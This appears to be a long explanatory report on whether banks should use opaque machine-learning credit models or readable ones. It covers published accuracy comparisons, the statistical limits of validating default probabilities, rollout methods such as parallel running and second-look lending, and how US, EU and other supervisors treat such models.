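A lender has little reason to accept a model that is hard to repair and hard to explain unless it predicts better than a readable one. Opaque models often do predict better in published comparisons, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on which readable model the researchers chose. The tests also cover only loans that lenders made, in years with available data, so a good result is weaker evidence about future lending than it seems.

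### How much accuracy a readable model gives up

Researchers used a trade credit insurer's records on more than 50,000 credit exposures to European companies to compare how much a lender would earn with opaque and readable models. They trained each model mainly on data from 2019 and tested it on the next three years. Their simulated lender put €100 into every exposure that a model rated safe enough, charged interest based on that model's estimated probability of default, and lost 45 per cent of the debt when a company defaulted. The lender earned 0.15 to 0.20 percentage points more a year with the best opaque model, a neural network, than with the best readable one, or €150,000 to €200,000 a year on €100 million of loans.

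The best readable models were two additive ones, an explainable boosting machine and a model whose curves came from small neural networks. They earned as much as the boosted trees, even without interaction terms. Forcing ten of the curves to rise or fall as experts expected did not worsen the results. The gap between models grew when the lender accepted more risk, and at the strictest cut-off an additive model earned the most. Traditional readable models such as logistic regression did worse.

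The neural network's lead may be partly due to how the simulation set prices. Borrowers accepted whatever rate a model produced, up to a cap. If a company's true PD was 1 per cent and a model estimated 1.15 per cent, the lender would earn about 15 basis points more on that loan than with an accurate model. The neural network was also among the worst models at ranking borrowers by risk, and the simulation showed no positive link between AUC and profit across all the models.

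FinRegLab estimates that machine learning could increase approvals by up to 4 per cent, or roughly two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages at 2023 levels. The estimate comes from simulations in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), which used the records of about 425,000 US consumers who had opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. The simulations compared logistic regression with XGBoost, a widely used form of gradient boosting, and did not include neural networks.

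For a cautious lender with a cut-off of 3 per cent, XGBoost raised approvals from 65.2 to 67.7 per cent of applicants when both models used credit bureau data, an increase of nearly 4 per cent in the number of people approved. It also approved at least 9 per cent fewer of the applicants who later defaulted. At higher cut-offs, the gain in approvals shrank or disappeared, but the number of approved defaulters fell by more.

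The national totals are based on the assumption that every lender with a similar cut-off still uses a model like the logistic regression. XGBoost could also use every eligible variable, while the logistic regressions used only a few, as is usual. In the experiment by Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, extra variables accounted for about 85 per cent of a similar advantage. When Zhao and Cochran combined a conventional credit score with bank account data, logistic regression raised approvals by 1.0 percentage point and XGBoost by only 0.4, although XGBoost ranked borrowers better. Two large card lenders, JP Morgan Chase and Capital One, supported the research.

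### Neural networks against trees

For years, the case for neural networks as the best models for credit data was weak. Most credit records are tables, and on tables gradient boosting usually predicted at least as well with less computing. The case for the newest networks is stronger. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Nine were tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks that developers train in advance on vast numbers of tables, many of them artificial. A bank gives such a model its past loans and their outcomes along with the new applications, and the model estimates each applicant's probability of default (PD) without further training.

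The table shows each model's average AUC. For four of the models, Baesens and colleagues also compared the average PD with the actual default rate.

| Model | Type | AUC | Average PD, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | Foundation model | 0.764 | 1.42 too low |
| TabICLv2 | Foundation model | 0.760 | 0.68 too low |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.750 | 1.27 too high |
| T2G-Former | Neural network trained on the loans | 0.749 | – |
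| Basic neural network | Neural network trained on the loans | 0.740 | – |
| Logistic regression | Readable | 0.715 | 0.08 too low |

The best network trained only on the loan data performed as well as the best boosted trees, and the two leading foundation models did slightly better than both. TabPFN-3 led CatBoost by 0.014, which means it ranked 14 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter. It beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets, but a further analysis found a 43 per cent chance that the difference was too small to matter. The original TabPFN, also a foundation model, ranked borrowers worse than logistic regression.

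TabPFN-3 underestimated the average PD on all 14 datasets. A lender that only needs to rank applicants could tolerate this, but a bank that used the raw PDs to calculate provisions or capital would set aside too little. Recalibration can correct the average, but nobody has yet established how well it works for these models when defaults are few.

The benchmark included no additive models among its 33 methods, so it lacks the evidence most important to the argument about readability. Logistic regression was the main readable alternative, as it was for Zhao and Cochran.

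### The view that complexity adds little

Rudin's claim that readable models can usually match opaque ones holds up better for modern readable models than for logistic regression. According to event notes published by the SME Finance Forum, Andrés Alonso of the Bank of Spain reported that machine learning can beat logistic regression by up to 20 per cent, but that lenders give up less accuracy for interpretability than many people fear. These findings are compatible because the first compares machine learning with logistic regression, while the second compares an unconstrained model with one that developers have made easier to understand.

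de Haro Rodríguez and Alonso, in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*, describe a test of the second kind. With two colleagues, they trained XGBoost on Lending Club data with and without monotonic constraints. Accuracy differed only in the second decimal place, and both versions relied mainly on the same inputs. However, the constraints pulled individual estimates towards the average, so risky borrowers looked safer and safe ones riskier. Some people who later defaulted saw their estimated risk fall by more than people who repaid. A lender that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this, and some borrowers would pay the wrong price. The constrained model was still a large ensemble of trees, so the test measures the cost of making a model behave sensibly rather than the cost of making it readable.

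On this evidence, a bank can expect a modest gain from replacing a logistic regression with an opaque model, and a smaller gain, or perhaps none, if it already has a good additive model. Only the trade credit data directly test the comparison with an additive model, and one portfolio is not enough to settle it.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Suppose a bank launches a model in January 2027 to predict whether borrowers will default within a year. The bank can't fully check the predictions for the first loans until January 2028, or for all the loans made in the first year until the end of 2028, after two years of using the model to make decisions.

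The wait for repayment data affects research as well. Zhao and Cochran wanted to avoid the disruption of the pandemic, but when they obtained their data, loans made after it did not yet have a year of repayments. They could not test the models on a later, stable period, so they set aside the loans from every fourth month for testing. They acknowledge that testing on loans from almost the same time as the training data tends to make models look better.

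Refused applicants never produce an outcome at all. Suppose a bank has always refused people with both high debt and a missed payment. Its records cover only the other three groups in the toy example, which default at 4, 6 and 5 per cent. Now write the toy network with an unknown weight k on its last term:

PD in per cent = 4 + 2d + 1m + k·max(0, d + m − 1)

The last term is zero for all three recorded groups, so every value of k fits the records perfectly. If training happens to give k = 0, the predicted PD for people with both problems is 7 per cent, and a bank with a cut-off of 8 per cent starts lending to them. The true value of k is 3, so they default at 10 per cent. This is underspecification, and no test on the bank's past loans could reveal it. A monotonic constraint would help only a little, by ruling out a predicted PD below 6 per cent.

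A readable model trained on the same records would have no better information about applicants with both high debt and a missed payment. But if the model had a separate term for that combination, a validator could check how many past borrowers the term was based on and would find none.

Lenders use reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. A simple version assumes that they would have behaved like approved applicants with the same recorded facts. This assumption fails if loan officers approved some weak applicants for good reasons that the records leave out, such as a wealthy guarantor. Zhao and Cochran had better data than most single lenders have, because it included people whom one lender had refused and another had accepted, but they had no outcomes for people whom every lender refused.

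Past data may also lack an ordinary recession. Zhao and Cochran used loans from 2018 and 2019, when the US economy was growing. The trade credit researchers tested their models on the pandemic years, when governments were supporting many companies. Baesens and colleagues split each dataset at random, so they did not test their models on a later period. All three rankings could be correct for the conditions they covered and still be a poor guide to how the models would perform in the next downturn.

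### How many defaults a test needs

Chance limits what a bank can learn even from complete and recent outcomes. Suppose it has 2,000 loans, each with a true PD of 1 per cent. It should expect 20 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from 20, is:

√(2,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 4.4

A count of 28 is about 1.8 standard deviations above 20. Chance alone would produce 28 or more defaults about one time in 20, so this result does not clearly refute the model.

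Suppose a model predicts a 1 per cent probability of default (PD) and 28 of 2,000 loans default. The usual 95 per cent range for the true PD runs from about 0.9 to 2 per cent, so the result does not confirm the model. At the top of that range, the bank's expected losses would be twice what the model predicted. If the bank raised an alarm only above 28 defaults, it would miss a true PD of 1.5 per cent about 40 per cent of the time. With 20,000 loans and the same default rate, the answer would be much clearer, because 280 defaults would be 5.7 standard deviations above the expected 200.

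Some portfolios, such as loans to large companies, may go for years without a default. If the true default rate is p, the chance of seeing no defaults in n independent loans is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that remains plausible is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

| Loans, none of which defaulted | Upper 95% bound on the default rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
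| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

If a model gives 300 companies a PD of 0.1 per cent and none defaults in a year, the result is consistent with the model, but it would also be unsurprising if the true PD were several times higher. The bank could pool ten years of results to get 3,000 observations, but only if it believed the companies and the economy had stayed much the same.

Both calculations assume that borrowers default independently, but they tend to default together, which makes a single year even less informative. Suppose the true PD is 0.5 per cent in two years out of three and 2 per cent in the third. A model that always estimates 1 per cent is right on average, but the bank will typically see about 10 defaults in a good year and 40 in a bad one. After two good years, it may wrongly conclude that the model is too cautious.

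The shortage of defaults also makes it hard to compare models. By a standard approximation, a model with an AUC of 0.75 on a portfolio with 20 defaults could easily score 0.06 higher or lower on another sample of the same size. That is four times the gap between TabPFN-3 and CatBoost. Testing both models on the same loans removes some of this noise, but a small bank may still be unable to tell which is better.

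Foundation models have their largest advantage where data are scarce. When Baesens and colleagues cut their larger datasets to 750 loans each, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.700, against 0.677 for CatBoost. With 30,000 loans, the gap was less than half as wide. When they removed defaults until only 0.25 per cent of borrowers defaulted, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.718, against 0.683 for CatBoost. A bank with a small or very safe portfolio therefore has the most to gain from such a model, but it also has the fewest outcomes with which to check it.

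### Evidence a bank can gather before launch

A bank that wants to rely on an opaque model needs several kinds of evidence, because one good test score cannot account for late outcomes, missing outcomes and untested conditions. Most of this evidence would also be useful for a readable model, but it matters more for an opaque one because a validator has fewer other ways to assess it.

FinRegLab calls a test on unseen borrowers from a later period the "gold standard" for detecting overfitting, which occurs when a model has learned chance patterns in its training data. In the trade credit study, every model's AUC fell by around 5 per cent over two years, which a random split of one year's data could not have shown. Developers should use the later data only once, at the end, because if they try 50 versions on it and keep the best, that version's score will partly reflect luck. A test on later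 data also covers only the conditions of that period.

**Subgroups.** Testing by group can reveal errors that cancel out in the total, but only if the groups are large enough. In Zhao and Cochran's sample, about 28,300 people had low or moderate incomes and no serious payment problems on record. About 550 of them (1.95 per cent) defaulted, which is enough for a precise test. A lender with a fiftieth of the data would have about 570 such borrowers and expect 11 defaults, give or take 3. It could detect a very large error in their PDs but not a moderate one.

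**Stress scenarios.** Lenders also change the input data to see how the model responds. Suppose the four groups in the toy example are equally large, and a recession causes half of the borrowers with clean records to miss a payment. The toy network's average PD rises from 6.25 to about 6.9 per cent. A validator can check that the rise is in the right direction and not absurdly large. But the scenario assumes that a missed payment indicates the same risk in a recession as before, which only data from a real downturn can test. If people with both problems now default at 15 per cent instead of 10, the true average is 8.75 per cent.

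**Repeatability.** Validators usually begin by rebuilding the model from its data. FinRegLab notes that this can be harder with machine learning, because training involves more randomness and updates to open-source software can change the outputs. In the trade credit study, researchers fixed their random seeds, trained and tested every model on two computers, and got identical results. They then ran a more demanding check by repeating the work with slightly different settings. With a foundation model, the PDs also vary with which past loans the bank supplies, and Baesens and colleagues call for research into how much the choice and even the order of those loans matter. If a vendor updates the model's weights, earlier test results may no longer apply. Repeatability tests can rule out some accidental results, but they don't detect errors that the model makes every time.

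Some banks require developers to build a more traditional, readable model for comparison. FinRegLab reports that developers generally propose a complex model only if it predicts better, but that banks differ on how much better it must be. An old logistic regression would be too easy to beat, so a fair comparison needs a readable model with the same data, well-chosen interactions between variables and as much tuning as the complex model.

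Borrowers on whom the two models disagree provide the most evidence about which model is more accurate. Suppose the network estimates a 2 per cent probability of default for 400 approved borrowers and the readable model estimates 6 per cent. The network predicts 8 defaults and the readable model 24. If 10 borrowers default, the result is well within chance for the network but almost three standard deviations below the readable model's prediction. Those 400 loans could show which model is more accurate, while 2,000 loans with similar estimates might not. The bank still has to wait a year for the outcomes, and it sees them only for people it approved.

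**Independent replication.** Developers make many reasonable choices about data and settings, so another team might reach a different result. Zhao and Cochran cite three earlier studies of machine learning in lending whose results differed. One found wider gaps between some groups of borrowers, one found little effect on access to credit, and one found a substantial improvement. A bank can ask a second team to rebuild and test the model without seeing the first team's code. If both teams use the same records, any errors in those records will affect both results, so a test on another lender's loans is stronger evidence.

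Anyone replicating a test of a foundation model should also check whether the test data were among the tables used to train the model, since it could then have memorized the answers. Memorization is unlikely to explain TabPFN-3's largest gain over CatBoost, because that gain came on a private set of 100,000 loans.

### Running the new model unseen

In parallel running, the new model scores every live application but the old one makes the decisions. Loan officers do not see the new scores, so the scores can't influence them. The bank learns within days whether the data arrive correctly and whether the default probabilities match those the developers obtained. FinRegLab notes that software differences between development and live use can shift a model's outputs, and parallel running would reveal such a shift before it affected anyone.

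Parallel running can also test some, but not all, of the new model's decisions. Suppose 10,000 people apply. The old model approves 7,000 and the new one would approve 7,300.

| | Old model approves | Old model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **New model would approve** | 6,600 people | 700 people |
| **New model would refuse** | 400 people | 2,300 people |

After a year, the bank knows how everyone in the first column repaid, so it can check whether the 400 people the new model would have refused defaulted more often than the rest. It learns nothing about the 700 extra people the new model would have approved, because the old model refused them. Yet these extra approvals are much of the promised benefit.

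During a parallel run, a model does not affect anyone's behaviour because people do not see its decisions. Once it goes live, brokers may learn which applications it accepts and adjust what they send, so a successful parallel run cannot rule out such changes in behaviour.

### Lending to people the old model refused

The bank can test those extra approvals by using the new model for a second look at only the people the old model has refused. FinRegLab explains that this appeals to banks trying out an unfamiliar model because a second look can turn a refusal into an approval but never the reverse, which reduces the risk of complaints.

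If the new model gives the 700 people an average PD of 6 per cent, the bank should expect 42 defaults, give or take about 6. If 70 default, the model's estimate is clearly too low. If each loan is £10,000 and the bank recovers half after a default, the 28 unexpected defaults would cost it £140,000, and 28 more people would have a default on their record. A smaller trial would limit the harm but provide less evidence. With 100 loans, the bank would expect 6 defaults, and 10 would not clearly show that the estimate was too low.

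A second look tests the new model's extra approvals but not its extra refusals, the reverse of a parallel run, so the 400 people whom the new model considers too risky still get their loans. FinRegLab notes that this limits the benefit for lenders and borrowers, and that banks do not generally use second-look models to set more accurate prices. It suggests deciding early how to monitor the model and when to consider a wider role for it. The bank can collect outcomes for three of the four groups in the table if it gives refused applicants a second look and also runs the new model, without acting on the results, on everyone the old model approves.

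The fourth group, the 2,300 people whom both models reject, stays untested unless the bank lends to some of them at random. Testing this group would be the most expensive, because both models predict that many of them would default. The lack of testing matters less while the bank has no plan to lend to such people, but if it later loosened the cut-off, it would be relying on PDs that nobody has checked.

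Second-look lenders also have to decide what reasons to give applicants whom both models refuse. According to FinRegLab, many lenders take the reasons from the first model, because it made the negative decision. Others take them from the second, because the applicant would have got the loan if that model had approved it. The choice affects whether applicants learn why they didn't get the loan. It also affects what the bank learns from the trial, because a lender that never produces reasons from the new model will not find out how well it can explain that model's refusals before giving the model a wider role.

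### Rehearsing the withdrawal

A rehearsal shows whether the bank can stop using the new model and keep lending. Staff switch a live portfolio to the fallback model for a day, check that the fallback still receives all its inputs and produces correct refusal notices, and record how long the switch takes. They should also compare its decisions with those the new model would have made, to estimate what a longer withdrawal would cost.

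The time taken to replace a faulty model matters because losses accumulate while it runs. Suppose a fault causes a lender to approve 100 extra people a day, each with a 10 per cent probability of default. If each loan is £10,000 and the lender recovers half after a default, the expected loss is £500 per loan, or £50,000 a day before interest. A lender that switches models within a day of finding the fault loses about another £50,000, while one that needs 30 days to revive its old scorecard loses about another £1.5 million.

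A successful rehearsal reduces losses from errors in the model's default probabilities only after the bank notices them, and it isn't evidence that the probabilities are right. If a fault shows up only in defaults a year later, the bank may already have made 36,500 bad loans at that rate, and a quick switch can't undo them.

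## What supervisors have accepted, restricted and refused

While drafting Basel II in 2001, the Basel Committee warned that a black box gives no confidence in its default probabilities if staff do not understand it well. The warning never became a ban. The final text of 2004 requires a bank to satisfy its supervisor that a model predicts well and will not distort capital requirements. The model must be accurate on average across the range of borrowers and have no known material biases, and people must review the ratings it assigns. A bank that buys a model cannot use the seller's trade secrets to excuse missing documentation.

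An opaque model can pass all of these tests. The additive scorecard in the toy example is readable and has exactly the right average, but it fails the bias test once someone notices that it understates the risk of the riskiest group. The word "known" slightly favours opaque models, because a bias that nobody has found does not count, and biases are harder to find in a large network.

Basel standards bind a bank only once its country has written them into law. Supervisors add guidance, usually non-binding, on what they consider good practice, and examiners decide what to ask for at each bank. An examiner can therefore object to a model that is lawful.

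### US guidance before 2026

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. The agencies asked banks to review every model at least once a year and to document each one in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand its operation, limits and main assumptions. If a bank found significant deficiencies during validation, it was supposed to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them.

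The phrase "how it operates" has no obvious meaning for a neural network. A developer can fully describe the data, layers and training procedure and still be unable to explain why the model gives shop owners in one town high probabilities of default. SR 11-7 left examiners to decide whether such a description was enough.

In a 2021 handbook for its examiners, the OCC described explainability as something banks typically consider when they use complex models. It said the appropriate level depends on how the model is used and the risk of that use. A network that rejects mortgage applications would therefore need to be more explainable than one that picks transactions for an investigator to review.

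Banks treated SR 11-7 as more than advice. According to a writer in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. In 2021 the banking agencies adopted regulations confirming that guidance does not have the force of law and that examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

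### What changed in April 2026

The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new text is attached to the Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC sent the same guidance to its banks with a bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), in which it also withdrew the 2021 handbook and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

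| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mostly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Depends on the model's purpose, method and changes |
| Judging the design | Review the documentation and the evidence for the method and variables | Critical analysis of the design, where interpretability measures or comparison with other models may be more practical than examining the theory |
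| List of the bank's models | Something banks should keep | Described as common industry practice |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The most important change for neural networks is that, under SR 26-2, validators can use comparison with other models to help establish that a model's design is sound. SR 11-7 already included such comparison, but mainly as a form of ongoing monitoring. A bank could therefore validate a network without showing how it reaches its PDs, provided the bank has compared the network with other models and checked the data, assumptions and results.

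Comparing the network with a scorecard provides weak evidence if both models learned from the same incomplete records. If the bank has always refused people with both high debt and a missed payment, the two models could make the same mistake about them. An interpretability measure such as SHAP would not reveal the mistake, because it would accurately show that the network has learned no interaction between the two problems. The bank would have used both methods the guidance suggests and still have the wrong PD for its riskiest applicants.

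SR 26-2 still addresses opacity by calling for more checking of complex models. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validation is complete, but it should then pay more attention to the model's limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use.

The agencies apply the guidance's principles to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the guidance clearly covers a network that estimates probabilities of default from a table of borrower data. It does not cover a language model that drafts a credit report. The tabular foundation models that did well in recent credit tests are harder to classify. Their design resembles that of language models, but they produce probabilities rather than text, so the guidance probably covers them. For models outside the guidance, the agencies let banks determine the controls through their own risk management.

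The $30 billion threshold leaves a different gap. Suppose a vendor sells the same network to 40 banks with $5 billion of assets each. Together they hold $200 billion, and a fault in the network would affect all of them at once, but none is in the guidance's main audience. The agencies say the guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank whose use of models is unusually extensive or complex. But that exception is judged bank by bank, and each bank in this group might have only one complex model.

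### What "no supervisory criticism" means

Under SR 26-2, a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. This mostly repeats regulations from 2021, which the agencies cite in a footnote. The agencies can still act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk.

In practice, an examiner cannot criticise a bank for never testing its network's PDs by group simply because the guidance recommends such analysis. But the omission becomes part of an unsafe practice if the examiner finds that the PDs on a large mortgage book are far too low and that the bank is short of provisions as a result. With a scorecard, an examiner might find the implausible weight that would lead to this shortfall before any loans default, but with a network the examiner is more likely to discover the problem when the losses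 occur.

The agencies also promised to publish "in the near future" a request for information about model risk, particularly from AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request invites comments from banks and others and creates no new duties. The agencies had apparently not published it by early December 2026.

### What examiners ask

Examinations are confidential, so most of what outsiders know about them comes from unnamed sources. In June 2026 Reuters spoke to three people familiar with recent examinations by the OCC and the Federal Reserve. Its report, which appeared in The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), describes examiners asking banks to map out how they use AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, checks on customers' identities and sanctions screening. They also wanted to know:

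- whether a system can reach or infer data beyond what the bank has authorised
- whether the bank can shut the system down, and who has the authority to do so
- how people oversee the system, and what the bank would do if it failed
- whether vendors and their subcontractors meet the bank's own standards
- how the bank would leave a vendor after a safety breach

According to the sources, examiners were gathering information and not yet restricting particular uses. They relied on consumer protection law and existing guidance on models and vendors, partly because they feared new guidance would soon be outdated.

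This is close to the view that a bank should rely on tests and limits on use. Almost all of the reported questions are about control, and none is about why a model gives one borrower a higher probability of default than another. The list may be incomplete, and it covers every kind of AI, but it suggests that a bank with a well-governed opaque model could have answered most of the examiners' questions. Examiners would learn more from the question about shutting a system down if they also asked when the bank last rehearsed a shutdown.

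According to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), the GAO found in May 2025 that federal financial regulators were already overseeing AI mainly through existing laws, guidance and risk-based examinations, although some had carried out examinations focused on AI.

By October the emphasis had moved further away from credit models. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) report in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* that three US regulators were asking banks about advanced AI, including whether they used Chinese technology and could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the ECB were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from disruption. These concerns are serious, but time examiners spend on cyberattacks leaves less for reviewing probability-of-default estimates.

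### The state examiners' guide

US states supervise banks alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a guide to help state examiners assess AI. According to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026), the guide contains questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and state agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. Those banks account for a smaller share of lending, because most of the largest banks have national charters and answer to the OCC.

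The guide fills two of the gaps in the federal guidance. It covers generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). It also covers many of the small banks below the $30 billion threshold. According to the group's press release, republished by Targeted News Service, the guide is also for state-licensed nonbank financial companies. Many online lenders are companies of this kind. The guide is a resource for examiners, so it does not by itself create a legal duty for lenders.

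### The OCC's "super intelligence" framework

Because the federal agencies had excluded generative AI, OCC examiners had no specific instructions for it until 4 November 2026. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued as Bulletin 2026-54, then gave them a framework for evaluating how banks use AI. Following a presidential order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything that the law previously called artificial intelligence, together with its promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. The term therefore covers even a small credit network, not just machines that surpass people.

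The framework's main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse increase. The bank may classify a system by those consequences, by how much freedom the system has to act and by how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting.

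Under this principle, how a bank uses a credit model matters more than whether the model is readable or opaque. Suppose a scorecard and a network could each decide the same 2,000 applications a day without human review. Both would start in the same risk tier, because they have the same autonomy and oversight, and a wrong decision has the same consequences. If the bank used the network only to advise loan officers, the network might belong in a lower tier than the scorecard.

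Explainability is still among the factors that a bank could consider under the framework, according to Morrison Foerster, along with how easily a decision can be reversed and how it affects customers. The law firm also reports that the OCC recognises that opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law. In monitoring, a bank may look for rare events that could cause material harm as well as checking average performance, which would help it find errors that a good overall result conceals.

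The framework distinguishes two kinds of human oversight. A human in the loop approves an output before the bank acts on it, as when a loan officer reviews every recommendation. A human on the loop watches the system and has the practical ability to intervene, as when a manager watches the daily refusal rate and can stop the model.

The document contains no enforceable standards, and according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), banks are not expected to use it to assess their own systems. But banks that know what their examiners will be reading have a reason to prepare for it. Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks typically comply closely with such nonbinding guidance.

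A national bank with an ordinary neural PD model should look first to the April guidance, which treats complexity as a source of risk. The new framework includes credit decisions in its list of uses, but the OCC explains in a footnote that the April guidance applies to models that are neither generative nor agentic, and that the framework is more relevant to the others.

### Capital models in the European Union

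EU supervisors have more direct power over models that determine capital. Under the Capital Requirements Regulation, which turns the Basel rules into EU law, a bank needs permission before it can base its capital on its own PDs. The regulation also requires documentation that lets an outsider understand why a borrower received a rating, reproduce it and judge whether it is appropriate. Board members must have a general understanding of the bank's rating systems.

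A bank can meet the requirement to reproduce a rating with any network, as long as it has kept the weights and data. The regulation does not specify how well an outsider must "understand" the rating, so a SHAP chart might be enough for one supervisor but not for another.

In 2021 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts detailed standards for EU banks, asked the industry about machine learning in models used to calculate capital requirements. It reported on the responses in August 2023. Banks still made limited use of machine learning for capital, and more often used it to support a traditional model, for example to select variables or to serve as a challenger. The EBA recommended that banks using machine learning analyse how each input relates to the output and whether that relationship makes economic sense. It also advised them to avoid unnecessary complexity, meaning too many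 inputs, unstructured data where conventional data would do, and complicated methods where a simpler one was available.

In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to internal models. The ECB expects these models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The guide describes how the ECB interprets the law when it decides on a bank's application, so a bank that ignores the guide risks a refusal even though the guide is not law.

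To meet both of the ECB's expectations, a network must be explainable and clearly better than a readable model. In the trade credit simulation, the best network earned slightly more than the best additive model but was among the worst at ranking borrowers. A bank could argue that the extra income justifies the complexity, but a supervisor concerned with capital could answer that it needs accurate PDs, not profitable prices, and that on this evidence the network offers no improvement.

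EU banks need their supervisors' approval for material changes to a capital model, so a bank that finds a serious fault cannot always retrain the network and use the new version immediately. It may have to hold extra capital or apply a cautious overlay while the supervisor reviews the change. A model that keeps learning from new data would be very hard to fit into this process.

The EU's AI Act treats the same probability of default (PD) differently depending on its use. Credit scoring of individuals is on the Act's high-risk list, while under its recitals, systems for calculating banks' capital requirements should not count as high-risk. However, banking law requires the PDs used to calculate a bank's capital requirements to also play an essential role in its credit approvals. A retail model can therefore belong to both categories, and a bank's supervisor could approve a network for capital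 calculations before the duties for high-risk systems apply to its use in lending.

### Other national approaches

Since May 2024, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied model risk principles to banks that have permission to use internal models to calculate capital requirements. It expects these banks to consider how interpretable and explainable a model is when judging its complexity, and to check complex and important models more closely. A bank that finds a weakness can restrict the model's use or adjust its outputs. Under the principles, opacity is a reason for more work, much as it is under SR 26-2, but the UK authority says it expects banks to meet its principles.

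Canada's bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published the final version of its own guideline in September 2025. It explicitly covers AI and machine learning, applies to insurers as well as banks, and takes effect in May 2027. Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, set out voluntary principles in 2018. Under these principles, customers can ask for a clear explanation of what data a firm used in a decision and how the data affected it. In November 2025 the central bank proposed broader guidelines on managing AI risks.

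FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, objects to results that nobody can understand or reproduce. It issued guidance on AI in December 2024, having observed that most firms concentrated on data protection and paid less attention to model risks such as errors, bias, instability and poor explainability. This is one of the few published observations of what supervised firms do, although FINMA did not name any of them.

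The central bank of the United Arab Emirates takes the strictest position, that a vendor's model is unfit unless the firm fully understands it. Applied literally, this would prevent banks from buying any large neural network, because even the vendor's engineers do not fully understand one. A bank could still buy a scorecard or a small additive model if the vendor disclosed it. Japan accepts validation based on the best information available, which would permit both kinds of model. Neither rule depends on how well the model predicts, so the UAE could reject an accurate network that Japan would accept.

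### Insurance supervisors

The international insurance supervisors' guidance offers a choice between simpler models, explanation tools and other safeguards. It does not bind national authorities because it is an application paper, which illustrates existing principles without adding requirements.

US states regulate insurance and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The NAIC has developed a tool to help state regulators identify financial and consumer risks in an insurer's use of AI. The tool's exhibits are optional and supplement the NAIC's existing examination procedures. Colorado has a binding regulation, in force for life insurers since 2023, on models that use outside data about consumers. Insurers must have a governance framework designed to determine whether these models discriminate unfairly. They can use an opaque model if they can meet that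 requirement.

### Decisions about actual models

Supervisors publish far more about how they intend to treat models than about what they have decided. No supervisor appears to have published a decision refusing a credit model because it was opaque, or approving a neural network for calculating capital. US law keeps examination reports confidential, and the ECB does not normally publish its decisions on individual banks' models, so the lack of published decisions is poor evidence of whether supervisors have refused or approved such models. Supervisors may have refused many opaque models, or banks may have withdrawn their applications or never applied.

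Most of the public cases concern consumer protection. In January 2025 the CFPB reported on examinations of lenders that used credit scoring models, some of them based on machine learning. Examiners found disparities in approvals and prices for Black and Hispanic applicants, as well as deficient compliance management systems, according to WBK's *CFPB Issues Supervisory Highlights on Advanced Technologies*. The examiners also used open-source software to search for alternative models, and found some that appeared to reduce the disparities while predicting about as well as the lenders' models.

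The examiners had essentially used the Rashomon effect. Without knowing how the lender's model worked, they could show that another model performed just as well and treated people more equally. The same method would work on any network whose training data the examiner can obtain. But the CFPB has since removed disparate impact from Regulation B, so examiners now have a weaker legal basis for acting on what they find.

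The nearest thing to a public approval is the CFPB's 2017 letter to Upstart. The CFPB's staff said they did not intend to recommend action against the company under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for using its model. In return, Upstart agreed to report on the model's results. In a comparison the CFPB published in 2019, the model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. The letter covered only discrimination law and did not certify the accuracy of the model's default probabilities.

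The CFPB renewed the arrangement in 2020 and ended it in June 2022 at Upstart's request, because the company wanted to add many variables to its model without waiting for the CFPB to review them. Lenders that update their models every few months will often come into conflict with supervisors that review each version.

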